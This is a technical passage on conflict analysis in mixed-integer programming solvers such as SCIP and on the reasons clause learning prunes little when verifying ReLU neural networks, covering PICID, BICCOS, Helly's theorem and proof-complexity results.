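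Restarts are also less attractive in mixed-integer programming than in SAT. A SAT solver loses little by abandoning its search tree, because its learned clauses record what it has already ruled out. A mixed-integer solver that restarts loses the stored information that lets it solve each open subproblem's linear program quickly. SCIP restarted only right after processing the root, and only if it had fixed enough variables there. When Achterberg also allowed restarts later in the search, the average running time rose by 4% to 6%.

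### Dropping the splits that a proof can spare

PICID keeps every split whose bound appears in the Farkas proof of a conflict. Achterberg's method also tests whether the proof would still hold without some of those bounds:

1. Compute the total $d$ that the multipliers reach under the subproblem's bounds. It is negative, which is the contradiction.
2. Look for a bound that the solver can loosen to its earlier value while $d$ stays negative.
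3. Loosen it, update $d$, and return to step 2. Stop when no such bound remains.

In the three-neuron example from the section on PICID, this test would remove the unnecessary literal $r_3$ that PICID keeps.

Each step takes a small calculation and doesn't require solving another linear program. But the result depends on the order in which the solver undoes the splits. Suppose $d = -2$ and undoing three splits would raise it by 1.5, 1 and 0.8. If the solver undoes the first split, $d$ becomes −0.5 and the other two have to stay. If it undoes the other two, $d$ becomes −0.2 and only the first split remains in the conflict. Achterberg proved that finding the smallest set of bound changes that keeps a linear program infeasible is NP-hard. A more thorough heuristic took far too much time, so SCIP used the simple one.

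SCIP then treats the remaining bounds like the literals of a false clause. If propagation derived one of them, SCIP can trace it back to earlier bounds, as a SAT solver would. This can yield several conflicts from one failure. Achterberg used these conflicts only to fix variables and tighten bounds and, unlike BICCOS, did not add them to the relaxation.

The proof must also use only constraints that hold throughout the tree. If it uses a cutting plane that is valid only in one branch, SCIP has to either remove that cut, which works only if the program stays infeasible, or use the conflict only in that branch. DeepCDCL has a similar problem when Marabou refutes a subproblem using triangles that it narrowed after a split.

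### Conflicts from a bound

The same idea works when a subproblem fails because of its bound. Suppose a solver is maximising and has found a solution worth 10, while the current subproblem's bound is 7. With the same multipliers, undoing splits A, B and C would raise the bound by 1, 1.5 and 4. The solver can undo A and B, which gives 9.5, but must keep C. If the best solution were worth only 8.5, it could undo either A or B but not both. The length of the conflict therefore depends on how far the bound is from the threshold. SCIP can also re-solve the dual problem after loosening some variable bounds, which may improve the subproblem's bound and let SCIP drop more splits.

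Witzig, Berthold and Heinz (2016) explain in *Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* that these conflicts become weaker, relative to what the solver needs, each time it finds a better solution, because they are based on an old solution's threshold. In one of their configurations, SCIP deleted such conflicts once the best solution had improved by 5%.

A verification query has a fixed threshold, such as the 2.5 in the small network, so its conflicts don't age in this way. But a verifier stops splitting as soon as the bound passes the threshold. If the bound passes only narrowly, the verifier can drop few of the splits from the conflict.

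### Fewer subproblems did not always mean less time

Achterberg tested conflict analysis on 244 mixed-integer programs from ten public test sets, with a one-hour limit for each. The baseline was SCIP with conflict analysis switched off, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning better than most of the experiments on ReLU networks do. The table shows the average change from that baseline.

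| What SCIP learned from | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found by propagation | −14% | −7% |
| Also infeasible linear programs | −17% | −8% |
| The same, but keeping unused conflicts longer | −28% | −12% |
| Propagation, infeasible linear programs and bounds | −31% | −8% |
| Also the trial branches used to choose splits | −32% | −6% |
| All of these, with no limits on effort | −36% | +1% |

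With the most aggressive setting, the solver visited the fewest subproblems but was slightly slower than with no learning. Achterberg attributes the slowdown to the time spent analysing failures and managing the stored conflicts.

Achterberg's separate papers on the method show the same trade-off. In the first report, *Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2005), conflict analysis halved the number of subproblems on feasible programs but increased total time by 15%. The 2007 journal version, which has the same title, reports 18% fewer subproblems and 11% less time on general programs.

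### Circuits gained the most

The results behind these averages differ greatly between types of problem. The next table shows the results for six of the test sets when SCIP learned from propagation, infeasible linear programs and bounds.

| Problem class | Programs | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip verification, all infeasible | 25 | −75% | −39% |
| Combinatorial game | 7 | −49% | −21% |
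| Mixed-integer knapsack | 41 | −53% | −11% |
| Sports scheduling | 7 | +20% | −2% |
| Fixed-charge network flow | 20 | +1% | +9% |
| Fixed-charge transportation | 16 | +2% | +23% |

Conflict analysis had an even larger effect when Achterberg extended SCIP with special constraints for circuits and used it to verify multipliers. For one type of 9-bit multiplier, the solver needed 384 seconds and about 57,000 subproblems with conflict analysis, compared with 4,322 seconds and 1.4 million subproblems without it. For widths of 10 to 14 bits and a limit of two hours per problem, the solver finished all 20 problems with conflict analysis and none without it.

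So conflict analysis did help mixed-integer programming as clause learning had helped SAT, but mainly on problems similar to those where SAT solvers had already succeeded.

### Keeping the proof instead of a clause

A Farkas vector can also produce a linear constraint directly. The solver adds up the original constraints, weighted by the vector's multipliers, and leaves out the bounds that came from splits. The resulting constraint holds everywhere in the tree but contradicts the bounds of the failed subproblem. The solver can use it to tighten variable bounds in another branch, but it does not tighten the relaxation, because it is a combination of constraints that the linear program already contains.

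Witzig and colleagues tested this technique, called dual ray analysis, in SCIP. Their baseline was SCIP with Achterberg's method, not SCIP without learning. They used a standard benchmark, MIPLIB 2010, and a second set of programs on which at least one configuration had learned from more than 100 failures.

| Test set | Method | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPLIB 2010 | Dual ray analysis alone | +37% | +17% |
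| MIPLIB 2010 | Both methods | −5% | −2% |
| Programs with many conflicts | Dual ray analysis alone | +62% | +26% |
| Programs with many conflicts | Both methods | −25% | −17% |

The two methods therefore complement each other, although Witzig and colleagues used only a basic version of dual ray analysis. The larger gain was measured on a set of problems chosen because learning happened often in them, so it doesn't represent mixed-integer programs in general.

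They note that the combined constraint is often dense, meaning it contains many variables. This makes it slower to process, and the solver may need to tighten many bounds before the constraint has any effect. But it preserves the numbers in the proof, so it can apply to several combinations of splits. Planet, DeepCDCL and PICID all instead reduce a failure to a list of phases.

According to Witzig and colleagues, Gurobi used dual ray analysis in 2016. A verifier that gives its queries to Gurobi, as Venus does, may therefore already benefit from a form of conflict learning.

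### Inequalities that force several variables at once

Mexi and colleagues tried to learn stronger constraints from each conflict. Their method comes from pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. An example is

$$2(1-p_1) + 2p_2 + 3p_3 \ge 4.$$

If $p_1 = 1$, the first term is zero, and the other two can reach 4 only if $p_2$ and $p_3$ are both 1. So the inequality forces two variables at once, while a clause can force only its last unassigned literal.

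To learn such an inequality, the solver starts from the constraint that failed and adds the constraint that forced the most recently assigned variable in it, scaled so that this variable cancels. A simple sum may no longer contradict the current assignment, so before adding, the solver weakens the forcing constraint and rounds its coefficients to preserve the contradiction. It repeats these steps until it reaches a useful constraint, as a SAT solver does when it merges clauses.

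The method was tested on 195 programs with only 0–1 variables from MIPLIB 2017, each in five variants. The times and subproblem counts below are averages over the 374 variants that every configuration solved.

| What SCIP learned | Solved, out of 975 | Seconds | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 394 | 46.2 | 320 |
| Clauses | 405 | 40.6 | 259 |
| Inequalities, with the best rounding method | 420 | 40.4 | 241 |

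Clauses reduced the time by 12%. Inequalities hardly reduced it further, but they let SCIP solve 15 more problems.

Mexi and colleagues also found that 35% of the learned clauses and 59% of the learned inequalities fixed a variable at least once, even though the clauses averaged 82 literals and the inequalities 80. More of the inequalities did so because one with large coefficients can fix a variable while most of its variables are still open.

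Surprisingly, even a third of such long clauses had an effect. One likely reason is that the other constraints in these programs fix many variables after each split, so a long clause can become active after relatively few splits. SCIP also rejects conflicts that contain more than 15% of the variables, and in the experiments, accepting very long ones did make it slower.

The 2023 method works only if all the variables are 0 or 1, which excludes ReLU queries, since their inputs and neuron values are continuous. In *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2024), Mexi, Serrano and colleagues extended the method to programs that mix 0–1 and continuous variables. On MIPLIB 2017, the extended method ran faster than SCIP's default settings, needed fewer subproblems and solved more problems. A ReLU query has this mixed form, so the extended method could in principle learn inequalities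 for network verification.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

Subproblems fail in almost the same way in neural network verification as in mixed-integer programming. A network verifier also closes a subproblem because of a linear relaxation or a bound, and the proof can involve many neurons. Adding Achterberg's test for unnecessary splits to PICID would take little extra work, because PICID already has the multipliers and bounds the test needs.

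An UNSAT query is also an infeasible program, like the chip-verification problems that gained so much. But those problems come from circuits, where many constraints connect only a few bits. If $c$ is the output of an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$, then

$$c \le a, \qquad c \le b, \qquad c \ge a + b - 1.$$

Setting $c$ to 1 immediately fixes $a$ and $b$, which may fix the inputs of other gates. The solver can trace these steps back to find a short reason for a conflict, and can use the resulting clause elsewhere in the search after a few splits.

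The usual mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network, like NeuralSAT's initial formula, has no constraint that directly connects two neurons' phases. The binary variables that indicate the phases affect one another only through weighted sums, and in a fully connected layer, each sum includes every neuron in the previous layer.

The fixed-charge problems may be a better guide to ReLU networks than the circuits. In them, using a route incurs a fixed cost, and a 0–1 variable $r$ records whether the route is open. The flow $f$ along a route with capacity $u$ must satisfy $f \le u\,r$, which has the same form as the constraint $h \le u\,r$ on a ReLU's output. In both cases, 0–1 variables switch continuous quantities on and off and interact mainly through sums of those quantities. On the fixed-charge problems, Achterberg's conflict analysis barely changed the number of subproblems and made SCIP 9%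 to 23% slower.

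## Why do learned clauses prune so little in dense networks?

The fixed-charge problems suggest that conflict analysis struggles when 0–1 variables interact only through sums, but they don't show why. Five explanations are plausible for ReLU networks. Parts of them appear in published work, and the rest is inferred from short calculations and from experiments that weren't designed to distinguish between the explanations.

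### The starting formula has nothing to chain through

In PICID and NeuralSAT, the SAT solver starts only with the tautologies $r_i \lor \neg r_i$, whereas a SAT solver that checks a circuit starts with clauses that connect the gates. Isac and colleagues write that "the Boolean part of the query is trivial", so every learned clause comes from a contradiction in the arithmetic. No learned clause can therefore exclude a real violation, so the first version of PICID can return SAT as soon as Marabou finds a violating input that fits the phases chosen so far, without choosing the remaining phases.

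The effect on clause length is an inference. In the six-clause formula from the first section, conflict analysis found a clause with two literals because every chain of consequences from the last guess to the conflict ran through $p_4$. Such a bottleneck can easily arise when each clause connects only two or three variables. In a fully connected network, each neuron's output enters the sum of every neuron in the next layer. A split therefore affects the network's output through all of those neurons, including those whose phases are still open, so a single derived phase can rarely replace the split in a learned clause.

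Adding Boolean structure helps, which supports the idea that learned clauses prune little in dense networks because that structure is missing. Clause learning did best on PICID's queries with extra conditions on the phases, and conflict analysis in SCIP did best on chip verification. Davis and Wu's lookahead lemmas, which record what fixing a phase forces, also helped.

The lack of links between neurons at the start can't be the whole explanation. PICID starts every ordinary query with the same trivial formula, yet it was much faster than Marabou on UNSAT queries, including those about handwritten digits. Its reason clauses also add links as the search goes on, and from then on the length of those clauses matters more than the initial lack of links.

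### A dense layer brings many phases into each conflict

An AND gate has two inputs. A neuron in a fully connected layer of a digit classifier may have 256, and its input is

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j h_j.$$

To prove that $z$ stays below some value, a verifier needs an upper bound on each $h_j$ whose weight $w_j$ is positive and a lower bound on each $h_j$ whose weight is negative. Training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so nearly every neuron in the layer appears in the proof.

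However, many of these splits don't add a literal to the clause. A ReLU satisfies $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ in both phases, so a proof that needs only a lower bound on a neuron's output can often omit the neuron's phase, as in the three-neuron example from Isac and colleagues. If positive and negative weights are about equally common, a clause could perhaps omit half of the splits in a layer.

A good splitting rule tends to avoid neurons that matter only through their lower bounds. The triangle relaxation is already exact on its lower side, so splitting on such a neuron can't improve the bound in both branches. Rules such as BaBSR, which *Learning to Split* describes as scoring each candidate by its estimated effect on the bound, favour neurons whose upper bounds are too loose, and the proof then needs the phases of those neurons.

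The results don't support density as the main cause. Conflicts should be shorter in convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. On one small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, the cuts that BICCOS inferred from conflicts coincided with a drop in the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614. But the cuts helped much less on the large convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The digit networks on which PICID did well are also fully connected. These comparisons use different verifiers and baselines, however. A fair test would measure conflict lengths in dense and sparse networks of the same size with one verifier.

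### Good splits leave little to shorten

Suppose a verifier has to show that the correct class always scores higher than some other class. It computes a lower bound on the difference between the two scores, and a subproblem is UNSAT once this bound is above zero. The bound starts at −1.0, and four splits raise it:

| Split | Gain | Lower bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.00 |
| A | 0.30 | −0.70 |
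| B | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The proof succeeds with a margin of 0.05. If the gains add up, removing even the weakest split lowers the bound to −0.15, so the verifier can't drop any of the four splits. The shortest clause it can learn is therefore the full-path clause, which prunes nothing in its own tree.

This is not an unlucky choice of numbers. Let the gains along a path be $g_1, \dots, g_k$ and the final margin $m$. The verifier stops splitting as soon as the bound is above zero, so the bound before the last split was at most zero, which means $m \le g_k$. Dropping split $i$ leaves a bound of $m - g_i$, and this is above zero only if

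$$g_i < m \le g_k.$$

So the verifier can drop a split only if that split gained less than the last split on the path. If a splitting rule always makes the split with the largest gain first, the gains never increase along the path, and no split can be dropped, however long the path is.

This argument is a derivation, not a published result, but it is consistent with BICCOS, which tries to drop the splits that improved the bound least.

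A network from *Learning to Split* shows the opposite case, where a poor split leaves something to remove. It has inputs $x_1 \in [-1,1]$ and $x_2 \in [0,1]$, with

$$z_1 = 2x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = h_2 - h_1,$$

and the query is whether $y$ can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier makes the first neuron inactive, then $y = h_2 \ge 0$, and the subproblem is UNSAT after one split. If it makes the second neuron inactive first, $y = -h_1$ may still be as low as −2, so it has to split again. Making the first neuron inactive then gives a conflict, and conflict analysis can drop the unnecessary split on the second neuron. The resulting clause, $r_1$, spares the verifier one check in the branch where the second neuron is active. A verifier that started with the first neuron would have had that information from the beginning.

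In this example, clause learning only repairs a bad choice of split, so better splitting rules should capture some of the same benefit. *Learning to Split* used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to train a splitting rule for Marabou on about 5% of the queries in about two hours. On the remaining queries, the rule reduced average verification time by 6% to 56% compared with Marabou's built-in rules, without learning any clauses. Reusing conflicts across queries saved 26% and 47% in two of Elsaleh and colleagues' tasks. The queries differ, so this comparison shows only that the two gains are of similar size.

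The calculation with fixed gains leaves out two things that can make clauses shorter.

First, a split may raise the bound much more in one phase than in the other. Suppose a split gains 0.05 if the neuron is active and 0.60 if it is inactive, and two further splits gain 0.60 each. On the path through the active phase, the bound reaches $-1.0 + 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 0.25$. It would stay positive without the first split, so the verifier can drop that split from the clause. The shortened clause has two literals and also applies in the inactive branch, but it can fix a phase there only after one of the two further splits. That split already raises the bound to $-1.0 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 0.20$ and closes the subproblem. In general, the phases that are easy to drop are those that raise the bound little, so the shortened clause becomes available in the opposite phase, where the bound is already higher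 and the clause helps least.

Second, the gains from different splits can overlap. If two splits exclude the same impossible case, either may be enough, although both looked useful when the verifier made them. Recomputing the bound can also find better multipliers for the remaining splits. This is one reason BICCOS checks each shortened conflict by recomputing the bound instead of adding up scores.

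The success rate of those checks would be the most direct test of the margin argument. Zhou and colleagues report how many cuts BICCOS obtained, but not how many attempts failed.

### More inputs allow longer conflicts

A first-layer neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in the input space (a line with two inputs, a plane with three) and inactive on the other. Both sides are convex, so Helly's theorem can be used to limit the length of some conflicts. The theorem states that if finitely many convex sets in $d$ dimensions have no point in common, then some $d+1$ or fewer of them have no point in common.

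To apply it, take the part of the input box that satisfies each chosen first-layer phase. These parts are convex. If the phases contradict one another, no input belongs to all of the parts, so some set of at most $d+1$ phases is enough for a conflict. For ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs, that is at most 6 phases, even if the path contains 40 splits on first-layer neurons. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, the limit is 785, which is longer than any realistic path, so it doesn't restrict the size of a conflict in practice.

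Low dimension also makes such contradictions much more common. An ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons in its first layer. Their boundaries divide the five-dimensional input space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, each with its own combination of phases. There are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, conceivable combinations, so at most one in 475 million can occur. With 784 inputs and 256 first-layer neurons, by contrast, some input typically exists for every combination. The phases then contradict one another only because the query restricts the inputs to a small box.

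The limit of $d+1$ fails in the second layer, even with a single input. Let $x$ range over $[0,4]$, and take four second-layer neurons with

$$z_k = |x - c_k| - 0.6, \qquad c_k = 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 2.5,\ 3.5.$$

The first layer can compute the absolute value, because $|x - c| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c-x)$. Every $x$ in the range is within 0.5 of one of the four centres, which makes that centre's neuron inactive, so the four active phases conflict. Any three of them are compatible, because at $x = c_k$ every neuron except neuron $k$ is active. The shortest clause therefore has four literals, although Helly's limit for one input would be two.

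The same pattern on $[0,n]$ gives a conflict with $n$ phases, none of which can be removed. The theorem does not apply to deeper neurons because they can be active in several separate parts of the input space, and such a set is not convex. Fixing first-layer phases can make it convex again, but the conflict may then have to include those phases too. Conflicts that involve the property have the same problem, since the output is also a nonlinear function of the input. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, so the guarantee covers only the 50 in the first layer.

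Input dimension also affects whether a verifier needs ReLU splits at all. When a network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes instead. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting on ReLUs is far more efficient than this in high dimensions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) developed a ReLU splitting rule for convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed. So the networks most likely to have short conflicts, those with few inputs, are also the ones a verifier can most easily handle without splitting on ReLUs, which leaves it no ReLU phases to learn from.

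In a later version of the PICID experiments, Isac and colleagues found that NeuralSAT proved 135 of 180 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT, while PICID proved 95. On the queries that all the tested methods solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average and PICID took 226. PICID learns shorter clauses, but NeuralSAT has tighter bounds and can divide the input box.

The evidence on input dimension is mixed. Elsaleh and colleagues' stored conflicts took effect most often, per conflict recorded, on the docking task, which has only four inputs. DeepCDCL gained most on ACAS Xu, which also has few inputs, but input partitioning may explain that gain.

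Other results don't fit this explanation, because clause learning also helped on some networks with many inputs. PICID's speedup was larger on the digit networks than on ACAS Xu. In DeepCDCL's case study, conflicts with one or two phases settled a query about a network with 784 inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier on which BICCOS reduced the search so much has 3,072 inputs. These results don't contradict Helly's theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest conflict. A high-dimensional network can have short conflicts, for example if the query allows only small changes to the input and one or two neurons dominate the output.

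### Each conflict takes a bound computation

A SAT solver finds conflicts by looking up clauses, and on many formulas it can analyse thousands of conflicts per second. A network verifier has to propagate bounds through the whole network or solve a linear program before it can establish that a subproblem has failed. In the robustness task, Elsaleh and colleagues recorded about 107 conflicts in an average of 234 seconds, or roughly one every two seconds. Their program doesn't record a conflict if it already has a shorter one that covers it, so the number of failures may have been higher.

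Several parts of CDCL are less effective with so few conflicts. A hundred conflicts give VSIDS little basis for ranking several hundred neurons. Merging also requires enough overlapping clauses. A SAT solver learns so many clauses that it can still benefit from learning when many of them are useless.

Verifiers that run on graphics processors, by contrast, find many conflicts, but not many short ones. On the CIFAR-10 classifier where β-CROWN visited 63,810 subproblems per verified hard query, its limit was 200 seconds, so it processed more than 300 subproblems per second. About half of the nodes in a complete binary tree are failures, and each failure gives a conflict. Shortening these conflicts takes extra computation because BICCOS has to compute another bound to check each shortened one.

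Checking a shortened conflict takes about as long as visiting one subproblem, so to save time, each check has to remove more than one subproblem from the rest of the search, on average. Dividing the drop in subproblems by the number of cuts in Zhou and colleagues' results gives about 270 subproblems per cut on the small CIFAR-10 classifier, about 3 on CIFAR-100, and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are rough because each configuration verified a slightly different set of queries, and they leave out the failed checks.

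The small gains on the two benchmarks with large networks fit the explanation. Each bound takes longer to compute there, so a verifier can visit fewer subproblems before the time limit. Without cuts, the verified queries needed only about 900 to 1,900 subproblems on average, so not much search is left to prune by the time the verifier has learned any clauses.

This explanation doesn't easily account for DeepCDCL's case study, where five conflicts replaced ninety. If a few very short conflicts are enough, the number of conflicts can't be decisive, although having fewer conflicts makes the verifier less likely to find those short ones.

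### Learning works poorly on thousands of subproblems at once

Graphics processors are fast because they do the same calculation on many subproblems at once. VeriStable, for instance, handles up to 4,000. All the subproblems in a batch start before any of them has failed, so a conflict from one can't help prune the others.

In a full binary tree of 4,095 subproblems where only the 2,048 leaves fail, a depth-first solver learns its first conflict after 12 subproblems and can use it in the rest of the search. A verifier that processes a whole level at a time needs only 12 rounds, but it learns its first conflict in the last round, when no search is left. Real trees are less regular, and some branches fail early, but a verifier with large batches still learns later, relative to its total work, than one that handles subproblems one by one.

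Pruning also saves less time when subproblems are solved in batches. If a batch has room for 4,000 subproblems and only 2,500 are waiting, removing 100 of them hardly shortens the round. A new clause is most likely to apply in branches near the conflict. A depth-first solver returns directly to a nearby branch, but a batch may contain subproblems from all over the tree.

Zhou and colleagues state part of this argument. Search order doesn't change the total work in β-CROWN, so developers can choose the order that suits the hardware. Depth-first search is slightly preferable because it uses memory more efficiently. BICCOS lacks this flexibility because it searches breadth-first.

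BICCOS's shared list of cuts also shows that sharing is possible on a GPU. The obstacles are the timing of the conflicts and the small saving from each one. Batching can't explain the weak results on CPUs either. Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou's depth-first search, and most of the stored conflicts still had no effect.

### In theory, learning can be exponentially better

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be in different logical systems, gives the strongest reason to expect more from clause learning. The rule for merging two clauses is called *resolution*, and it derives $A \lor B$ from $A \lor p$ and $B \lor \neg p$. A refutation of a formula applies this rule until it produces the empty clause, which can never be true.

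A search that only splits and backtracks corresponds to a *tree-like* refutation, in which each derived clause can be used only once and must be derived again for any further use. General resolution allows derived clauses to be reused, and *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that this makes the shortest refutation exponentially shorter for some formulas.

Clause learning can take advantage of this. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011), Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal proved that a slightly modified solver with unlimited restarts can efficiently reproduce any resolution refutation. They also showed that resolution limits the method, since every run of a clause-learning solver translates into a resolution refutation at most $n$ times as long, where $n$ is the number of variables.

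*Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) credits two later groups (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley; Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche) with proving the result for more realistic models of CDCL. If a formula has a refutation of length $L$, some CDCL run refutes it in at most $O(n^4 L)$ steps. Whether CDCL needs restarts for this was still open in 2023.

Similar results hold for solvers that use a theory solver. *Two simulations about DPLL(T)* (2012) matches plain DPLL(T) to a proof system without lemmas. It matches DPLL(T) with learning, backjumping and restarts to a proof system with a *cut rule*, which allows a proof to establish a lemma once and then use it. Robere, Kolokolova and Ganesh (2018), in *The Proof Complexity of SMT Solvers*, define a version of resolution that includes steps from a theory. They prove that an SMT solver with clause learning, restarts and ideal decisions can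 efficiently reproduce refutations in this system.

These theorems assume ideal decisions, so they show that a short run exists but don't guarantee that a solver will find it. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) shows that a solver that makes completely random decisions and restarts often enough efficiently simulates refutations in which every clause has at most a fixed number of literals. This guarantee is useful only where short clauses are enough for a refutation, and dense networks seem to violate that condition.

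### A separation for constructed networks, but not for trained ones

Nobody seems to have published an exponential gap of this kind for ReLU verification, but the results for formulas imply one for specially constructed networks. The construction uses the same idea as the proofs that verification is NP-hard.

Take a Boolean formula with variables $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Give the network one input $x_i \in [0,1]$ per variable and the outputs

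$$m_i = x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1) = \min(x_i,\, 1 - x_i).$$

Since $m_i$ is zero only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, requiring $m_i \le 0$ forces each input to be a truth value. Each clause gets an output that sums its literals, with $x_i$ for $p_i$ and $1 - x_i$ for $\neg p_i$. The network can pass $x_i$ to these outputs through a ReLU that is always active. The query is whether every $m_i$ can be at most 0 while every clause sum is at least 1, and the answer is SAT exactly when the formula has a solution.

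Each unstable neuron represents one variable. Its active phase forces $x_i = 1$, and its inactive phase forces $x_i = 0$. If its phase is open, the triangle relaxation allows $x_i = 0.5$. A clause with two open literals then has a sum of at least 1, so the relaxation can satisfy it without deciding either. The relaxation therefore becomes infeasible only when unit propagation on the formula would also reach a conflict.

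A verifier that splits on ReLUs and uses these triangles therefore searches the same tree as a SAT solver without clause learning. That tree is exponentially large for formulas whose tree-like refutations are exponentially long. A verifier with clause learning can first recover each clause of the formula by splitting on its literals and recording the conflict. After a restart, it can continue as an ordinary CDCL solver, which can refute these formulas in a short run.

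This settles the question only for one particular relaxation and an artificial network, and stronger cuts might close the gap. The network is also very sparse, with each unstable neuron depending on a single input, and the clause structure is written into the query. There doesn't appear to be a comparable result in either direction for trained or densely connected networks.

### A clause saves much only if it replaces a large subtree

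The exponential gap arises when a solver reuses a clause that took a long time to derive. But most clauses in the verifiers described so far come from one failed subproblem, and deriving such a clause again takes only one bound computation.

Suppose the phases in a set $S$ are enough for the verifier's bounds to prove a subproblem UNSAT. The same multipliers give the same proof in any other subproblem that contains all of $S$, so the learned clause saves one bound computation there. If a subproblem contains all but one of the phases in $S$ and the remaining neuron is undecided, the clause fixes that neuron to the opposite phase. Without the clause, the verifier could split on that neuron and close one of the two branches immediately. The clause therefore again saves about one computation, although it also identifies a neuron that the verifier might not have chosen to split on.

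A clause can save much more if it summarises a whole refuted subtree. As in backjumping, the subtree's conflict is the union of the conflicts inside it, minus the splits made there. A split above the subtree is left out only if none of those conflicts includes it. If each of 10 conflicts omits the split with probability 1/2, independently of the others, all 10 omit it with probability $1/2^{10} = 1/1{,}024$. Conflicts in the same subtree are often related, so the real probability should be higher. But if each conflict already contains nearly every split on its path, the union will contain nearly every split above the subtree.

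Later queries avoid this difficulty because a conflict can help them without becoming shorter. If an earlier query refuted a whole subtree, the full-path conflicts from that subtree together rule out the phases at its top. In a narrower query, the SAT solver that Elsaleh and colleagues use can then rule out that region before the verifier explores it again. This may be why the conflicts saved so much time in their experiments despite having so few effects.
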